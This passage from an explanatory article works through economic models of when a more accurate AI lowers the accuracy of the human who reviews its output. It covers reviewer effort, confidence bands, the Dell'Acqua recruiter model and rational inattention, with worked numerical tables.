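| 2% | 1.1% (2.0 min) | 0.85% (4.3 min) | 0.31% (6.8 min) |
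| 1% | 0.67% (0.8 min) | 0.85% (0.8 min) | 1.0% (none) |
| 0.5% | 0.40% (0.3 min) | 0.5% (none) | 0.5% (none) |

The reviewer with the rising hazard rate lets through the fewest errors when the AI is poor, but hers is the only column in which team accuracy falls as the AI improves. It falls by only a tenth of a percentage point in total as the AI's error rate drops to 2%. The large fall comes between 2% and 1%, where she stops checking.

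### Two ways the flat result breaks

The flat result depends on the worker reading the whole draft even after she finds an error. Lijo also solves the case in which she stops at the first error, assuming each draft has at most one. If she finds no error, she keeps checking until the chance that the draft still contains one has fallen to q†, then passes it. The share of drafts she passes as clean that contain an error is therefore always q†. The drafts in which she finds an error end up correct, and there are more of them when the AI is worse. So even with a constant hazard rate, the team error rate rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.34% when the AI errs in 60% of drafts to 0.60% at 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

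If the reviewer stops early, team accuracy falls as the AI improves even when the hazard rate is constant. The team error rate is (1 − q)/(hL − 1), where h is the hazard rate at the point where she stops checking a draft that looks clean, and 1 − q grows as the AI improves. Accuracy rises only if the hazard rate falls with effort by enough to offset that growth. Once the AI's error rate is below 10%, the growth in 1 − q changes the team's error rate by at most about a tenth.

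The value of a worker's time can also change as AI improves. Qi and Wang use the same constant-hazard curve, but their worker divides limited hours among projects, so when she spends a minute on review, she gives up whatever she could have earned with it on the next project. A better AI makes the next project more likely to succeed, so she gives up more. Their condition for the best review time implies that a project fails with probability 1/(t + t₀ + 1), where t is review time and t₀ is the time it takes to set up a project, both measured in multiples of the mean time to find an error. As the AI improves, t falls and each project becomes more likely to fail.

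Suppose a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error, spends 45 minutes setting up each project and works a 40-hour week. When the AI fails on half of the projects, she reviews each for 8.9 minutes and completes 44.6, of which 8.5% fail. When the AI fails on a fifth, she reviews each for 3.8 minutes and completes 49.1, of which 9.3% fail. When it fails on a tenth, she stops reviewing and completes 53.3, of which 10% fail. The number of successful projects rises from 40.8 to 44.6 to 48, but the share that succeed falls. So a reviewer with more projects waiting may become less accurate as the AI improves, even if the detection curve, measured in minutes, has a constant hazard rate. The decline ends once she stops reviewing.

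### Detection proportional to effort, with a rising cost

In the simplest case where accuracy falls and then recovers, a reviewer chooses the detection rate d directly, and reaching it takes ½kd² of effort. Each extra point of detection takes more effort than the last. Suppose a clerk loses L = 60 minutes for each invoice error she misses, and k is 12, so k/L = 0.2. Finding half of the errors then takes her 1.5 minutes an invoice, and finding all of them takes six.

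Raising d a little saves qL per unit and costs kd per unit, so she chooses

**d = qL/k**

or d = 1 if that comes to more than 1. The team error rate is q(1 − qL/k).

| AI accuracy | Share of errors she finds | Cost of checking | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 85% | 75% | 3.4 minutes | 96.25% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 95% |
| 95% | 25% | 0.4 minutes | 96.25% |
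| 98% | 10% | 0.06 minutes | 98.2% |

Team accuracy is lowest when the AI's error rate q is k/(2L), here 10%. The team's error rate is then k/(4L), or 5%. If effort is measured by its cost in minutes, the hazard rate is 1/(kd(1 − d)) per minute, which is lowest at d = ½. While the clerk finds more than half of the errors, the hazard rate rises with effort, and a more accurate AI lowers team accuracy. Both effects reverse once she finds fewer than half.

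Her effort falls in a straight line as q rises, so nothing in this example jumps. A manager who moved from an 85% accurate AI to a 95% accurate one would measure the same team accuracy of 96.25% before and after, although it is lower for AIs in between. But the team's perfect score with an 80% accurate AI depends on the questionable assumption that six minutes are enough to find every error. If some errors escape however long she looks, the team starts below 100% and its accuracy has less room to fall.

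### The model of Athey, Bryan and Gans

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach the same curve by asking a different question. An employer must decide how good an AI to use and whether the AI or an employee should have the final say over which project to carry out, such as which applicant to hire. The best project for the employer is worth B to the employer and βb to the employee. The best project for the employee is worth b to the employee and αB to the employer. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree; when both are 1, the two sides want the same project. The remaining projects are bad enough that doing nothing is better than choosing a project without information.

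At first nobody knows which project is which. The AI finds out with probability E, without effort, and everyone knows E. The employee finds out with probability e if he makes an effort that lowers his payoff by g(e), and each further gain in e lowers it by more than the last. He chooses his effort before the AI reports. Then the side without the final say reports what it found, and the other side decides.

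If the employee has the final say, learning the payoffs gets him b. If he learns nothing, he falls back on the AI's recommendation, which exists with probability E and is worth βb to him. So he works until

**(1 − βE)b = g′(e)**

If the AI has the final say, what he learns makes a difference only when the AI has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E, and he works until

**(1 − E)b = g′(e)**

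The employee works at least as hard when he has the final say as when the AI does, and in both cases he works less as the AI's success rate, E, goes up. Take b = 1, β = 0.5 and a cost of ½e². With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the employee finds the answer 60% of the time when he has the final say and 20% of the time when the AI does. The authors describe the second case as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel", the phrase behind Dell'Acqua's title.

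Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the employer always to prefer a better AI. One is that α is low enough, since an employee who picks projects of little value to the employer is not worth motivating. The other is that

**g′(e) / (g″(e) × (1 − e)) ≤ 1**

at the effort he chooses under AI authority. This is the hazard-rate test in another notation. One more unit of cost buys an extra 1/g′(e) of finding the answer, so the hazard rate per unit of cost is 1/(g′(e)(1 − e)). It fails to rise with effort exactly when the ratio above is at most 1.

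With quadratic cost, b = 1 and interests fully aligned, both conditions give e = 1 − E, whoever has the final say. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that the AI succeeds plus the chance that it fails and the employee succeeds, or

**E + (1 − E)²**

Team accuracy is 100% with no AI, 81% with an AI that succeeds a quarter of the time (E = 0.25), 75% at E = 0.5, 81% again at E = 0.75 and 91% at E = 0.9. The invoice clerk's formula gives the same numbers if k/L is 1 instead of 0.2.

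The employer in this example prefers a less reliable AI whenever E is below one half, and prefers no AI to any imperfect one. If α is 0.8 and the AI has the final say, the employer prefers a less reliable AI when E is below 0.375 and no AI when E is below 0.75. Athey and colleagues use the term "unreliable AI" for one that an employer deliberately keeps less reliable than is technically possible. They find that a biased AI can serve a similar purpose. If the employee has the final say, an AI that tends to recommend projects he dislikes makes him work harder, because he is keener not to depend on it.

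The employer prefers a worse AI because it benefits from the outcome but pays nothing for the employee's effort. The employee's pay is fixed, and he stays in the job whatever his workload. Suppose instead that a good outcome is worth 1 to the employer and that the wage has to cover the employee's effort. Without an AI, the employer gets a certain success and pays ½ for it, which leaves ½. With an AI at E = 0.5, it succeeds three times in four and pays ⅛, which leaves ⅝. Its payoff is now E + ½(1 − E)², which rises with E throughout, so the employer prefers a better AI even though accuracy still falls to 75% at E = 0.5.

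The fall in accuracy also depends on the employee choosing his effort before he learns whether the AI has found the answer. If he learned this first, he would make the full effort whenever the AI had failed, and a better AI could only help. Aouad and colleagues found the same when their worker could judge the AI's output perfectly in advance.

Whether accuracy falls also depends on the shape of the cost of effort. In their general model, Athey and colleagues assume that the marginal cost of effort becomes infinite as e approaches 1, so nobody is ever sure to find the answer. The quadratic example doesn't meet this assumption, which is why a person without an AI succeeds every time in it. A cost with the slope g′(e) = e/(1 − e) does meet it, and the ratio in Proposition 1 then equals e, which is always below 1, so a better AI never lowers the chance of a good outcome. With b = 1, that chance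 is 50% without an AI, 67% at E = 0.5 and 91% at E = 0.9. But the assumption doesn't rule out a fall in general. With the slope e/√(1 − e), which also goes to infinity, the ratio exceeds 1 once the employee finds the answer more than two-thirds of the time. Judging whether a fall is likely therefore requires knowing how costly extra effort becomes when the employee is already nearly certain to find the answer, and few organisations have measured that.

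### Where the first-order condition fails

Checking until the next minute is worth no more than the reviewer's time gives the best level of effort only if each minute of checking is worth less than the one before. Otherwise, she may do better to skip the check altogether, so her effort can drop suddenly to zero as the AI becomes more accurate.

The simplest case is a systematic search that misses nothing. Every item on the list is equally likely to hold the error, so each minute of checking adds the same chance of finding it until the list is finished, and she checks either everything or nothing. The same was true of the clerk in the last section and of Lijo's AI reviewers, who could look up every figure and miss no errors.

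Jumps also appear when the start of a check achieves little. The three people who looked for the pixel found nothing in their first four or five glances. Similarly, a reviewer who must first work out what the draft is about would get almost nothing from one minute of checking. Huang and colleagues try two versions of this, one with a detection curve that starts out flat, 1 − e^(−αs²), and one in which the first bit of effort is the hardest, with an effort cost of √s. In both, the worker's optimal effort can jump from zero to a substantial level as her ability to verify improves.

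The rising-hazard column in the table above has such a jump. As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1.33%, the reviewer shortens her check from 10.7 minutes to 5.6, and the team error rate rises gradually from 0.20% to 0.38%. At 1.33%, the check saves her on average exactly as much time as it takes. Below that she doesn't check at all, and the team error rate jumps from 0.38% to 1.33%. At an AI error rate of 1%, her condition for the best effort still has a solution, a check of about four minutes, but that check would save her only 2.7 minutes, so it isn't worth doing.

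As in the all-or-nothing case, the accuracy the team loses equals the cost of the effort she drops divided by L, which here is 5.6/590, or 0.95 percentage points. If a reviewer spends her first minutes getting oriented, a detection curve measured with planted errors will stay near zero at the start, and the hazard rate at her present effort will understate the possible loss in accuracy.

Lijo proves that, whatever the shape of the curve, a reviewer who chooses her best checking time never checks for longer because she believes the AI makes fewer errors. A more accurate AI can therefore reduce her checking time gradually, reduce it suddenly or leave it unchanged. This holds as long as she sets the time in advance, every output looks equally likely to be wrong, and only the AI's error rate has changed.

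## Cases where the AI is sure and cases where it is not

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, so a reviewer can focus on the doubtful cases and accept the others without close checking. The clerk in the earlier sections had no scores, so every invoice looked equally likely to be wrong. With scores, an upgrade can lower team accuracy even if the reviewer checks the doubtful cases as carefully as before, because fewer cases look doubtful. Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper explains how this happens with a model that he then tested on 181 recruiters.

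### Dell'Acqua's model

A recruiter decides whether to hire each applicant. A share p of applicants are good. For each one, the AI sends a signal s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good applicants and low for the rest. Its probability density is

- a × s^(a−1) if the applicant is good
- a × (1 − s)^(a−1) if not

The number a, which is at least 1, measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 both densities are flat, so the signal carries no information. As a grows without limit, the signals of good applicants approach 1 and everyone else's approach 0.

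The recruiter combines the signal with p by Bayes' rule. Her *posterior*, the probability she gives to the applicant being good once she has seen the signal, is

**P = p s^(a−1) / [p s^(a−1) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(a−1)]**

If half of the applicants are good, a signal of 0.7 gives a posterior of 70% at a = 2 and 84% at a = 3. More generally, by Dell'Acqua's Lemma 1, a more precise AI raises the posterior when the signal s is above ½ and lowers it when s is below ½.

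She can now decide on the signal alone, or examine the applicant herself at a cost of C, which lies between 0 and ½. Examining always gives the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one nothing, so examining is worth 1 − C for certain. Going by the signal is worth P if she hires and 1 − P if she rejects. She therefore does the work only when

**C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C**

This is the clerk's stopping threshold, F/(dL), applied to one case at a time, with F = C and d = L = 1. If C is 0.2, she examines an applicant when a decision based on the signal would have at least a 20% chance of being wrong.

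A more precise AI makes the signal right more often, but it also pushes more posteriors outside the band from C to 1 − C. The recruiter doesn't examine those applicants, so nobody catches the remaining errors. For example, at a = 2 she examines an applicant with a signal of 0.7 and judges him correctly, but at a = 3 she hires him unexamined, with a 16% chance that he is no good.

### Team error when half of the applicants are good

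With p at ½, the posterior equals C at the signal r/(1 + r), where

**r = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a − 1))**

The recruiter rejects everyone below that signal without a look. A good applicant's signal falls below any value x with probability x^a, so this is how often she loses a good applicant. By symmetry, she hires a bad one unexamined equally often. Therefore

**team error = [r/(1 + r)]^a**

An AI that decided alone, hiring whenever s was above ½, would be wrong with probability (½)^a. The table sets C at 0.2.

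| a | AI-alone accuracy | Applicants she examines | Error rate among the rest | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Team error is the share of applicants she doesn't examine times the error rate among them. When the AI goes from 65% to 75% accuracy, that share quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while the error rate only falls from 14% to 10%. Team error peaks at 4.4%, when the AI alone is about 80% accurate. After that, the share has little room left to grow, so the falling error rate brings team error down. With a lower C, the peak is lower and occurs at a higher AI accuracy. It is 1.6% with an 85% accurate AI at C = 0.1, and 9% with a 75% accurate AI at C = 0.3.

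The recruiter herself gains each time the AI improves. Her combined loss from effort and errors falls from 0.20 per applicant with the useless AI to 0.16 at a = 2 and 0.09 at a = 3.

### What the proof of Theorem 1 establishes

Dell'Acqua's Theorem 1 is that "a more precise AI can result in less precise human/AI decision-making." In the proof, the recruiter examines everyone and makes no mistakes at a = 1, and the AI makes no mistakes as a goes to infinity. For any a in between, some signals are close enough to 0 or 1 to put the posterior outside the band, where she decides without examining and is sometimes wrong. Dell'Acqua concludes that accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision.

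The argument does prove that accuracy can't rise all the way. It doesn't prove a U, since a curve that is perfect at both ends and imperfect between them could dip several times. With equal priors the closed form fills the gap. If we write its logarithm as a function of 1/(a − 1), the slope changes sign exactly once for every C below ½, so there is one trough. (The proof also gives accuracy below the band as P, where it should be 1 − P, but nothing depends on this.)

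A more serious limitation is that p itself has to lie between C and 1 − C. Otherwise a recruiter with a useless AI examines nobody. Suppose that one applicant in ten is good and C is still 0.2. With no other information, she rejects everyone and is wrong 10% of the time. As the AI improves, team error falls to 7.6% at a = 1.5, 4.9% at a = 2 and 2.4% at a = 3, because the AI's signals lift some applicants' posteriors above 20% and she examines people she would otherwise have rejected. So the model predicts a loss from a better AI only where the reviewer would have examined applicants without one.

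### When the reviewer's own work can be wrong

The assumption that effort always yields the right answer makes a useless AI look as good as a perfect one. Dell'Acqua says he made this assumption for simplicity. He notes that if effort raised accuracy, but not to 100%, the U would become a J, with the left end dropping to the recruiter's own accuracy and the right end staying at 100%.

Suppose she gets 90% of the applicants she examines right, and ignores the AI's signal once she starts examining. Examining is now worth 0.9 − C, so if C is 0.2, she follows the AI once its confidence reaches 70%. Team accuracy starts at 90% with a useless AI, falls to 86% when the AI alone is about 69% accurate, and returns to 90% when the AI is about 83% accurate. Above that, the team is more accurate than she is alone.

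The accept-or-solve rule of Bansal and colleagues implies that less accurate people accept the AI's recommendations more readily. In the hiring example, a recruiter who would judge 70% or fewer of the candidates correctly on her own never examines any of them, so any increase in the AI's accuracy benefits the team.

Real reviewers may be far from perfect. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements were true, given a link to a web search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was 50%, which favors neither answer, people were right 62% of the time.

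### Whether distrust of the AI helps

According to Dell'Acqua's Theorem 2, people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions with it. A recruiter who underestimates the AI's precision has posteriors closer to the middle, so she examines more applicants, which can only help because examining never fails. With equal priors, C at 0.2 and an AI that is 87.5% accurate, a recruiter who thinks it is 75% accurate examines half of the applicants instead of a quarter, and team error is 0.8% instead of 3.7%.

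The proof uses a case where the signal is 0 and the posterior equals C. This case is impossible, because a signal of 0 gives a posterior of 0 for every a above 1, but the proof still works with any signal that brings the posterior to C. The argument again requires p to be inside the band. If one applicant in ten is good and a is 3, a signal of 0.7 means a 38% chance that the applicant is good, and the recruiter examines him. If she thinks a is 1.5, she puts the chance at 15% and rejects him unexamined, so her distrust lowers accuracy even though her own work is perfect.

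When her work can be wrong, the theorem fails for a more ordinary reason. Go back to the recruiter who is right 90% of the time, and give her the 87.5% accurate AI:

| What she believes about the AI | Team error |
|---|---|
| It is 87.5% accurate (true) | 7.8% |
| It is 75% accurate | 5.9% |
| It is useless, so she examines everyone | 10.0% |

Moderate distrust helps because it makes her examine applicants about whom the AI is 70% to 84% sure, and she is more accurate than the AI on those applicants. Complete distrust makes her overrule the AI even when it is more than 90% sure, and she makes more mistakes than it does in those cases.

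Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption rules out overconfident people who give too little weight to an AI more accurate than they are. The fact-checkers fit that description. When GPT-4o put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this mostly to the weight people gave their own evidence. Correcting that would have added 1.7 percentage points to their accuracy, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. Encouraging such people to distrust the AI would probably make them less accurate.

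### Counting the cases that leave the band

To apply the model to a real system, an organisation can run the old and new AI on the same past cases, with known answers, and count how many move out of the range of scores where reviewers put in effort. It can roughly estimate this range from logs of the time reviewers spend on each case. Effort will change less sharply at the edges of the range than it does in the model. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when its score was 50%, so they reduced their effort but did not stop checking.

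The count alone doesn't determine team accuracy, because the new AI also makes fewer errors on the cases that were already outside the band. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 cases are in the band under the old AI, and 300 of those are still in it under the new one.

| Cases | Errors that got through before | Errors that get through now |
|---|---|---|
| 300 that leave the band | 6, missed by reviewers | 15, made by the new AI |
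| 400 already outside | 32, made by the old AI | 20, made by the new AI |
| Total | 38 | 35 |

The upgrade helps slightly, but it would do harm if the new AI got 24 of the 300 wrong instead of 15. The 300 cases that remain in the band don't affect the comparison as long as reviewers handle them as before, but any case that moves into the band needs its own row.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a more general test, which doesn't require a sharp band. The curve V gives the reviewers' accuracy at each value of the AI's calibrated probability, and team accuracy is the average of V over all cases. A better AI spreads its probabilities further from the middle, for example by moving some cases from 50% to 15% and 85%. If V is convex (a straight line between any two points on it never runs below the curve), this spreading can't lower the average. In Dell'Acqua's model, V isn't convex, because it is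 100% inside the band and drops to 1 − C at the band's edges. With C at 0.2, moving cases from 50% to 15% and 85% cuts accuracy on them from 100% to 85%.

V would be convex if people always made the same effort, weighed the evidence correctly, and had evidence independent of the AI's. Similarly, in the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a more capable AI always helps a person who combines its evidence with her own optimally. A hump in the middle of the curve therefore suggests that reviewers make less effort, or weigh the evidence badly, when the AI is sure. The fact-checkers' curve had no such hump, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. Their estimated accuracy was 64% at an AI probability of 57%, compared with 73% at 24% and 79% at 81%. They did make less effort when the AI was sure, but the better information made up for it.

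The August 2026 version of their paper uses the curve to predict the effect of upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. The share of statements to which the AI gives a probability between 33% and 69%, the range where people are more accurate than the AI, falls from 45.5% to 13.9%. People who see the new AI's estimates should be right 83.0% of the time, up from 74.1%. The AI's accuracy alone rises from 73.3% to 86.4%, so the team goes from slightly better than its AI to worse. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it came from.

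Part of that fall in the share comes from a change in how the researchers obtained the probabilities. For GPT-4o, they used the model's internal probabilities for the words "true" and "false". They couldn't easily do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they asked it to state a probability. When they asked GPT-4o to state one too, only 33.2% of statements fell in the band, compared with 14.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also without web search.

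The AI's confidence scores must also match how often it is right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six AI labs how confident they were in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more, so a reviewer who checked only answers below 80 would miss most of the errors. Upgrading the model may not fix this, since *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated. The remedy is to recalibrate each model separately by grouping its past cases by raw score and replacing each score with the share of answers in that group that were right. Models often round their scores, which makes the groups uneven in size. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from models without a reasoning mode were multiples of five, compared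 with 61.1% for reasoning models. Moving the edge of a confidence band by one point can therefore greatly change the number of cases in it.

If an AI gives no scores, reviewers learn for themselves where to trust it, and an upgrade can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment in which people labelled objects as defective or not, either accepting an AI's answer or paying to get the right one. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the better version made new errors where the old one had been reliable, teams did worse than if they had kept the old one. This happened because people were checking the wrong cases, not because they had become lazier. An organisation that counts cases leaving the band should therefore also look at which kinds of case the new errors fall in.

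## When attention itself has a price: the rational inattention model

Dell'Acqua's recruiter spends a fixed amount of effort to examine an applicant and then knows the answer for certain. The theory of *rational inattention*, which grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims in 2003, describes effort more flexibly. A person may gather any evidence she likes, weak or strong, and the effort it takes is proportional to how much uncertainty it removes. She still makes mistakes, but she chooses which ones to guard against. *Unrestricted information acquisition* (2023) describes people in this theory as paying attention as if they were gathering information in the best possible way, though they need not calculate it consciously.

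If a reviewer loses as much from rejecting a right answer as from accepting a wrong one, the theory predicts that team accuracy stays the same as the AI improves, until she stops paying attention. From then on, team accuracy equals AI accuracy.

### The price of removing uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which comes from the mathematics of communication. If the AI is wrong with probability q, the reviewer's entropy in bits is

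**H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)**

This is 1 bit when q is 50%, 0.72 at 20%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.29 at 5%, and zero when she is certain.

Suppose an AI system answers yes or no to the question whether a policy covers a claim, and a reviewer accepts or overrides each answer. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. If she accepts a wrong answer (a missed error), she loses L = 60 minutes. If she overrides a right one (a false override), she loses W, which is also 60 minutes for now. The AI gives no confidence scores, so she starts each claim believing that the answer is wrong with probability q, and what she reads moves her to a posterior. She pays λ minutes for each bit of uncertainty that she removes on average:

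**cost of attention = λ × (H(q) − average entropy afterwards)**

The difference in brackets is the *mutual information* between her evidence and the truth. If λ is 14.1 minutes per bit and the AI is wrong half the time, reading until she is 95% sure either way reduces her uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, a burden of 10.1 minutes. This burden needn't equal the time she spends reading.

### Why the posteriors stay where they are

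She starts with entropy H(q) whatever she reads, so her plan affects only the remaining uncertainty. That uncertainty depends on the two posteriors at which she accepts and overrides. The best pair of posteriors is therefore the same for every q between them.

The choice rule of Matějka and McKay (2015) shows where the posteriors are. In their solution, the chance that she takes an action in a given state of the world is proportional to how often she takes it overall, multiplied by 2 to the power of its payoff divided by λ. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives two conditions:

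- P(AI wrong, if she overrides) = 2^(L/λ) × P(AI wrong, if she accepts)
- P(AI right, if she accepts) = 2^(W/λ) × P(AI right, if she overrides)

The two equations have two unknowns, the posteriors, and q appears in neither equation. Both multipliers here are 2^(60/14.1), or about 19, so 5% of the answers she accepts are wrong and 95% of the answers she overrides are wrong, which is 19 times the rate.

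The AI's error rate, q, determines only how often she reaches each posterior. Weighted by how often she reaches them, the two posteriors must average to q, so she overrides a share (q − 5%)/(95% − 5%) of the answers.

| AI error rate | Answers she overrides | Missed AI errors | False overrides | Team error | AI errors caught | Cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 95% | 10.1 min |
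| 20% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 5% | 79% | 6.2 min |
| 10% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 5% | 53% | 2.6 min |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | none |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | none |

Once the AI's error rate falls to 5%, an unread answer is as likely to be right as one she would accept after reading, so she accepts every answer without reading it.

Above that point, she looks for a different kind of evidence as the AI improves. When the AI is wrong half the time, she needs equally strong evidence to accept an answer and to override it. When it is wrong one time in ten, she accepts after a little reassurance, enough to lower the chance of an error from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. To override, she needs a finding about 171 times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. She therefore accepts doubtful answers and overrides only those that look clearly wrong, so she catches about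 half of the errors and almost never overrides a right answer.

Missed errors rise from 2.5% to 5%, but the reviewer also wrongly overrides fewer correct answers, and the two changes cancel. An auditor who counted only missed errors would wrongly conclude that the team was getting worse. Lijo's flat result, which came from a constant hazard rate, includes no false overrides, so missed errors alone stay constant.

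Team error on the plateau is 1/(1 + 2^(L/λ)), so it depends strongly on L, the loss from a mistake. If the reviewer lost 120 minutes to a mistake instead of 60, the multiplier 2^(L/λ) would be 361 and team error would fall from 5% to 0.28%. If she lost 30 minutes, team error would rise to 18.7%. Doubling λ, the price of attention, would have the same effect as halving the loss, and could happen when other work is pressing. In Lijo's model, by contrast, doubling the loss only halves the team error rate.

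### When a false override costs more than a missed error

If L and W differ, the two conditions still fix the posteriors, but the answers she accepts and the answers she overrides no longer have the same rate of mistakes. Write m for 2^(L/λ) and f for 2^(W/λ). Solving the equations gives

- share of accepted answers that are wrong = (f − 1)/(fm − 1)
- share of overrides that are mistaken = (m − 1)/(fm − 1)

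When the penalty for a false override, f, is larger than the penalty for a missed error, m, she overrides the AI only when she is very sure it is wrong, but accepts its answers with less certainty. The answers she accepts are therefore wrong more often than her overrides. As the AI improves, she accepts more and overrides less, and this shift toward the less accurate kind of decision lowers team accuracy until she stops giving the task any attention. When m is larger, team accuracy rises throughout as the AI improves.

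The table keeps the price of attention at 14.1 minutes a bit.

| AI error rate | Team error: missed error 60, false override 60 | Team error: missed error 60, false override 30 | Team error: missed error 30, false override 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 5% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| 22% | 5% | 8.4% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.3% | 5% |

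In the last column, she accepts answers that have a 22% chance of being wrong. As the AI's error rate falls towards 22%, team error rises to 22%, then falls again after she has stopped reading.

An employer can create this pattern unintentionally. Suppose each kind of mistake wastes 60 minutes, but the reviewer must fill in a 15-minute form whenever she overrides the AI. She then gains 45 minutes by overriding a wrong answer and loses 75 by overriding a right one. Team error is 6.9% when the AI is wrong half the time and 9.8% when it is wrong a fifth of the time. It peaks at 10.7%, when she stops overriding. Without the form, it would have stayed at 5%.

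Team accuracy need not fall if the extra loss is tied to the true answer rather than to disagreeing with the AI. Suppose she loses 60 minutes by refusing a covered claim and 30 by paying an uncovered one. When the AI's answer is yes, a false override wastes more time than a missed error, and her accuracy on those claims falls as the AI improves. When its answer is no, a missed error wastes more time, and her accuracy rises. If the AI gives each answer half the time and errs equally often on both, team error stays at 15.2% until the AI's error rate drops to 22%, and then falls.

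### Machine input and the two kinds of error

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) apply rational inattention to a person who receives a machine's input without effort. The person must decide whether a state is good or bad, and a correct decision is worth the same in either case. The machine reads one of two sources of information perfectly. If its reading is negative, the state is certainly bad. If its reading is positive, the state could still be good or bad, and the person can then attend to the other source.

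A customs clerk is in this position if a shipment may be released only when both its licence and its declaration are in order. Suppose half of the licences are in order and a fifth of shipments qualify for release. The machine checks only the licence, so a shipment that passes has a 40% chance of qualifying. If the clerk is 95% accurate, like the claims reviewer, the clerk's errors change as follows.

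| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a shipment that doesn't qualify | 0.83% | 0.97% |
| Holds back a shipment that does | 4.17% | 1.53% |
| Total error | 5% | 2.5% |

The machine settles half of the cases without error, and she is wrong in 5% of the others, so total error halves. But she releases slightly more bad shipments than before, because half of the shipments now come to her with a positive reading, which makes her more willing to believe they are fine.

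Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers overall accuracy. It doesn't always raise it, either. If 2% of shipments qualify and a positive reading lifts this to 4%, the clerk refuses everything with or without the machine. In the basic model, false negatives (holding back a good shipment) never increase. False positives (releasing a bad one) may increase, depending on how the person's belief before and after a positive reading compares with the range in which she pays attention:

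- If a positive reading leaves her below the range, here below 5%, nothing changes.
- If it brings her into the range, false positives go up.
- If it takes her beyond the range, she releases the shipment without reading further, and false positives go up only if she thought a good shipment unlikely at the outset. When a positive reading means a 96% chance, the cutoff is a prior of 20%.

According to the abstract of *Human and Machine*, the machine can also lead a person to put in more effort, particularly when she is short of time or has several tasks.

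The accuracy result holds because the clerk's accuracy curve passes the convexity test of Agarwal and colleagues. Her accuracy is 95% when the probability she starts with is between 5% and 95%, and it rises in a straight line to 100% as that probability approaches 0% or 100%. Moving cases from 50% to 15% and 85% leaves accuracy at 95%, and moving them to 2% and 98% raises it to 98%. In Dell'Acqua's model the first move lowered accuracy, because his recruiter stops examining applicants when examination would still improve accuracy a lot.

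A fallible machine changes the thresholds but not this argument, as long as the clerk knows how often the machine errs. False negatives can then increase too, though Boyacı and colleagues show that both kinds of error never increase together. They extend the accuracy result to a person who only partly trusts the machine, but their proof calculates her accuracy from her own diluted beliefs instead of the true odds. If a perfect machine gives a negative reading, for example, the shipment is certainly bad, but the proof still includes a chance that it is good and she wrongly holds it back. The proof therefore shows that she expects to be more accurate, but not that she actually is.

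The same paper has a version of the model with three possible answers, which matters for AI systems that choose among several categories. Suppose the AI proposes one of three expense accounts and, when it is wrong, the other two are equally likely to be right. For a reviewer with the claims reviewer's stakes and price of attention, team error stays at 9.5% (2/21) until the AI's own error rate falls to that level. She ignores errors that are rare enough. If the AI's account is right 82% of the time, a second account 15% and a third 3%, she never considers the third because its probability is below 1 in 21. She misses all the errors where the third account is right and is wrong on 5% of the remaining claims, so the total team error is 7.9%.

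### A plateau or a drop

The clerk with a fixed cost of checking lost F/L of accuracy when she stopped, because she went from a full check to none. The rationally inattentive reviewer reduces her effort smoothly to zero, so accuracy doesn't drop suddenly when she stops. When the AI's error rate is 5.1%, she spends about four seconds per claim and lowers team error by a tenth of a percentage point, so stopping makes no visible difference.

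Boyacı and colleagues show how much this depends on the freedom to choose evidence. They replace that freedom with a standard model of sequential testing (DeGroot, 1962), in which a person can only buy tests of a fixed quality. Each test is right 70% of the time and costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision. A person who starts at 50% buys one test and is right 70% of the time. If a machine first reads one source for her, free and without error, the reading is negative one time in six, which shows that the state is bad. Otherwise the chance of a good state rises to 60%, and a test is no longer worth buying. Her accuracy falls from 70% to 5/6 × 60% + 1/6 × 100%, or 66.7%.

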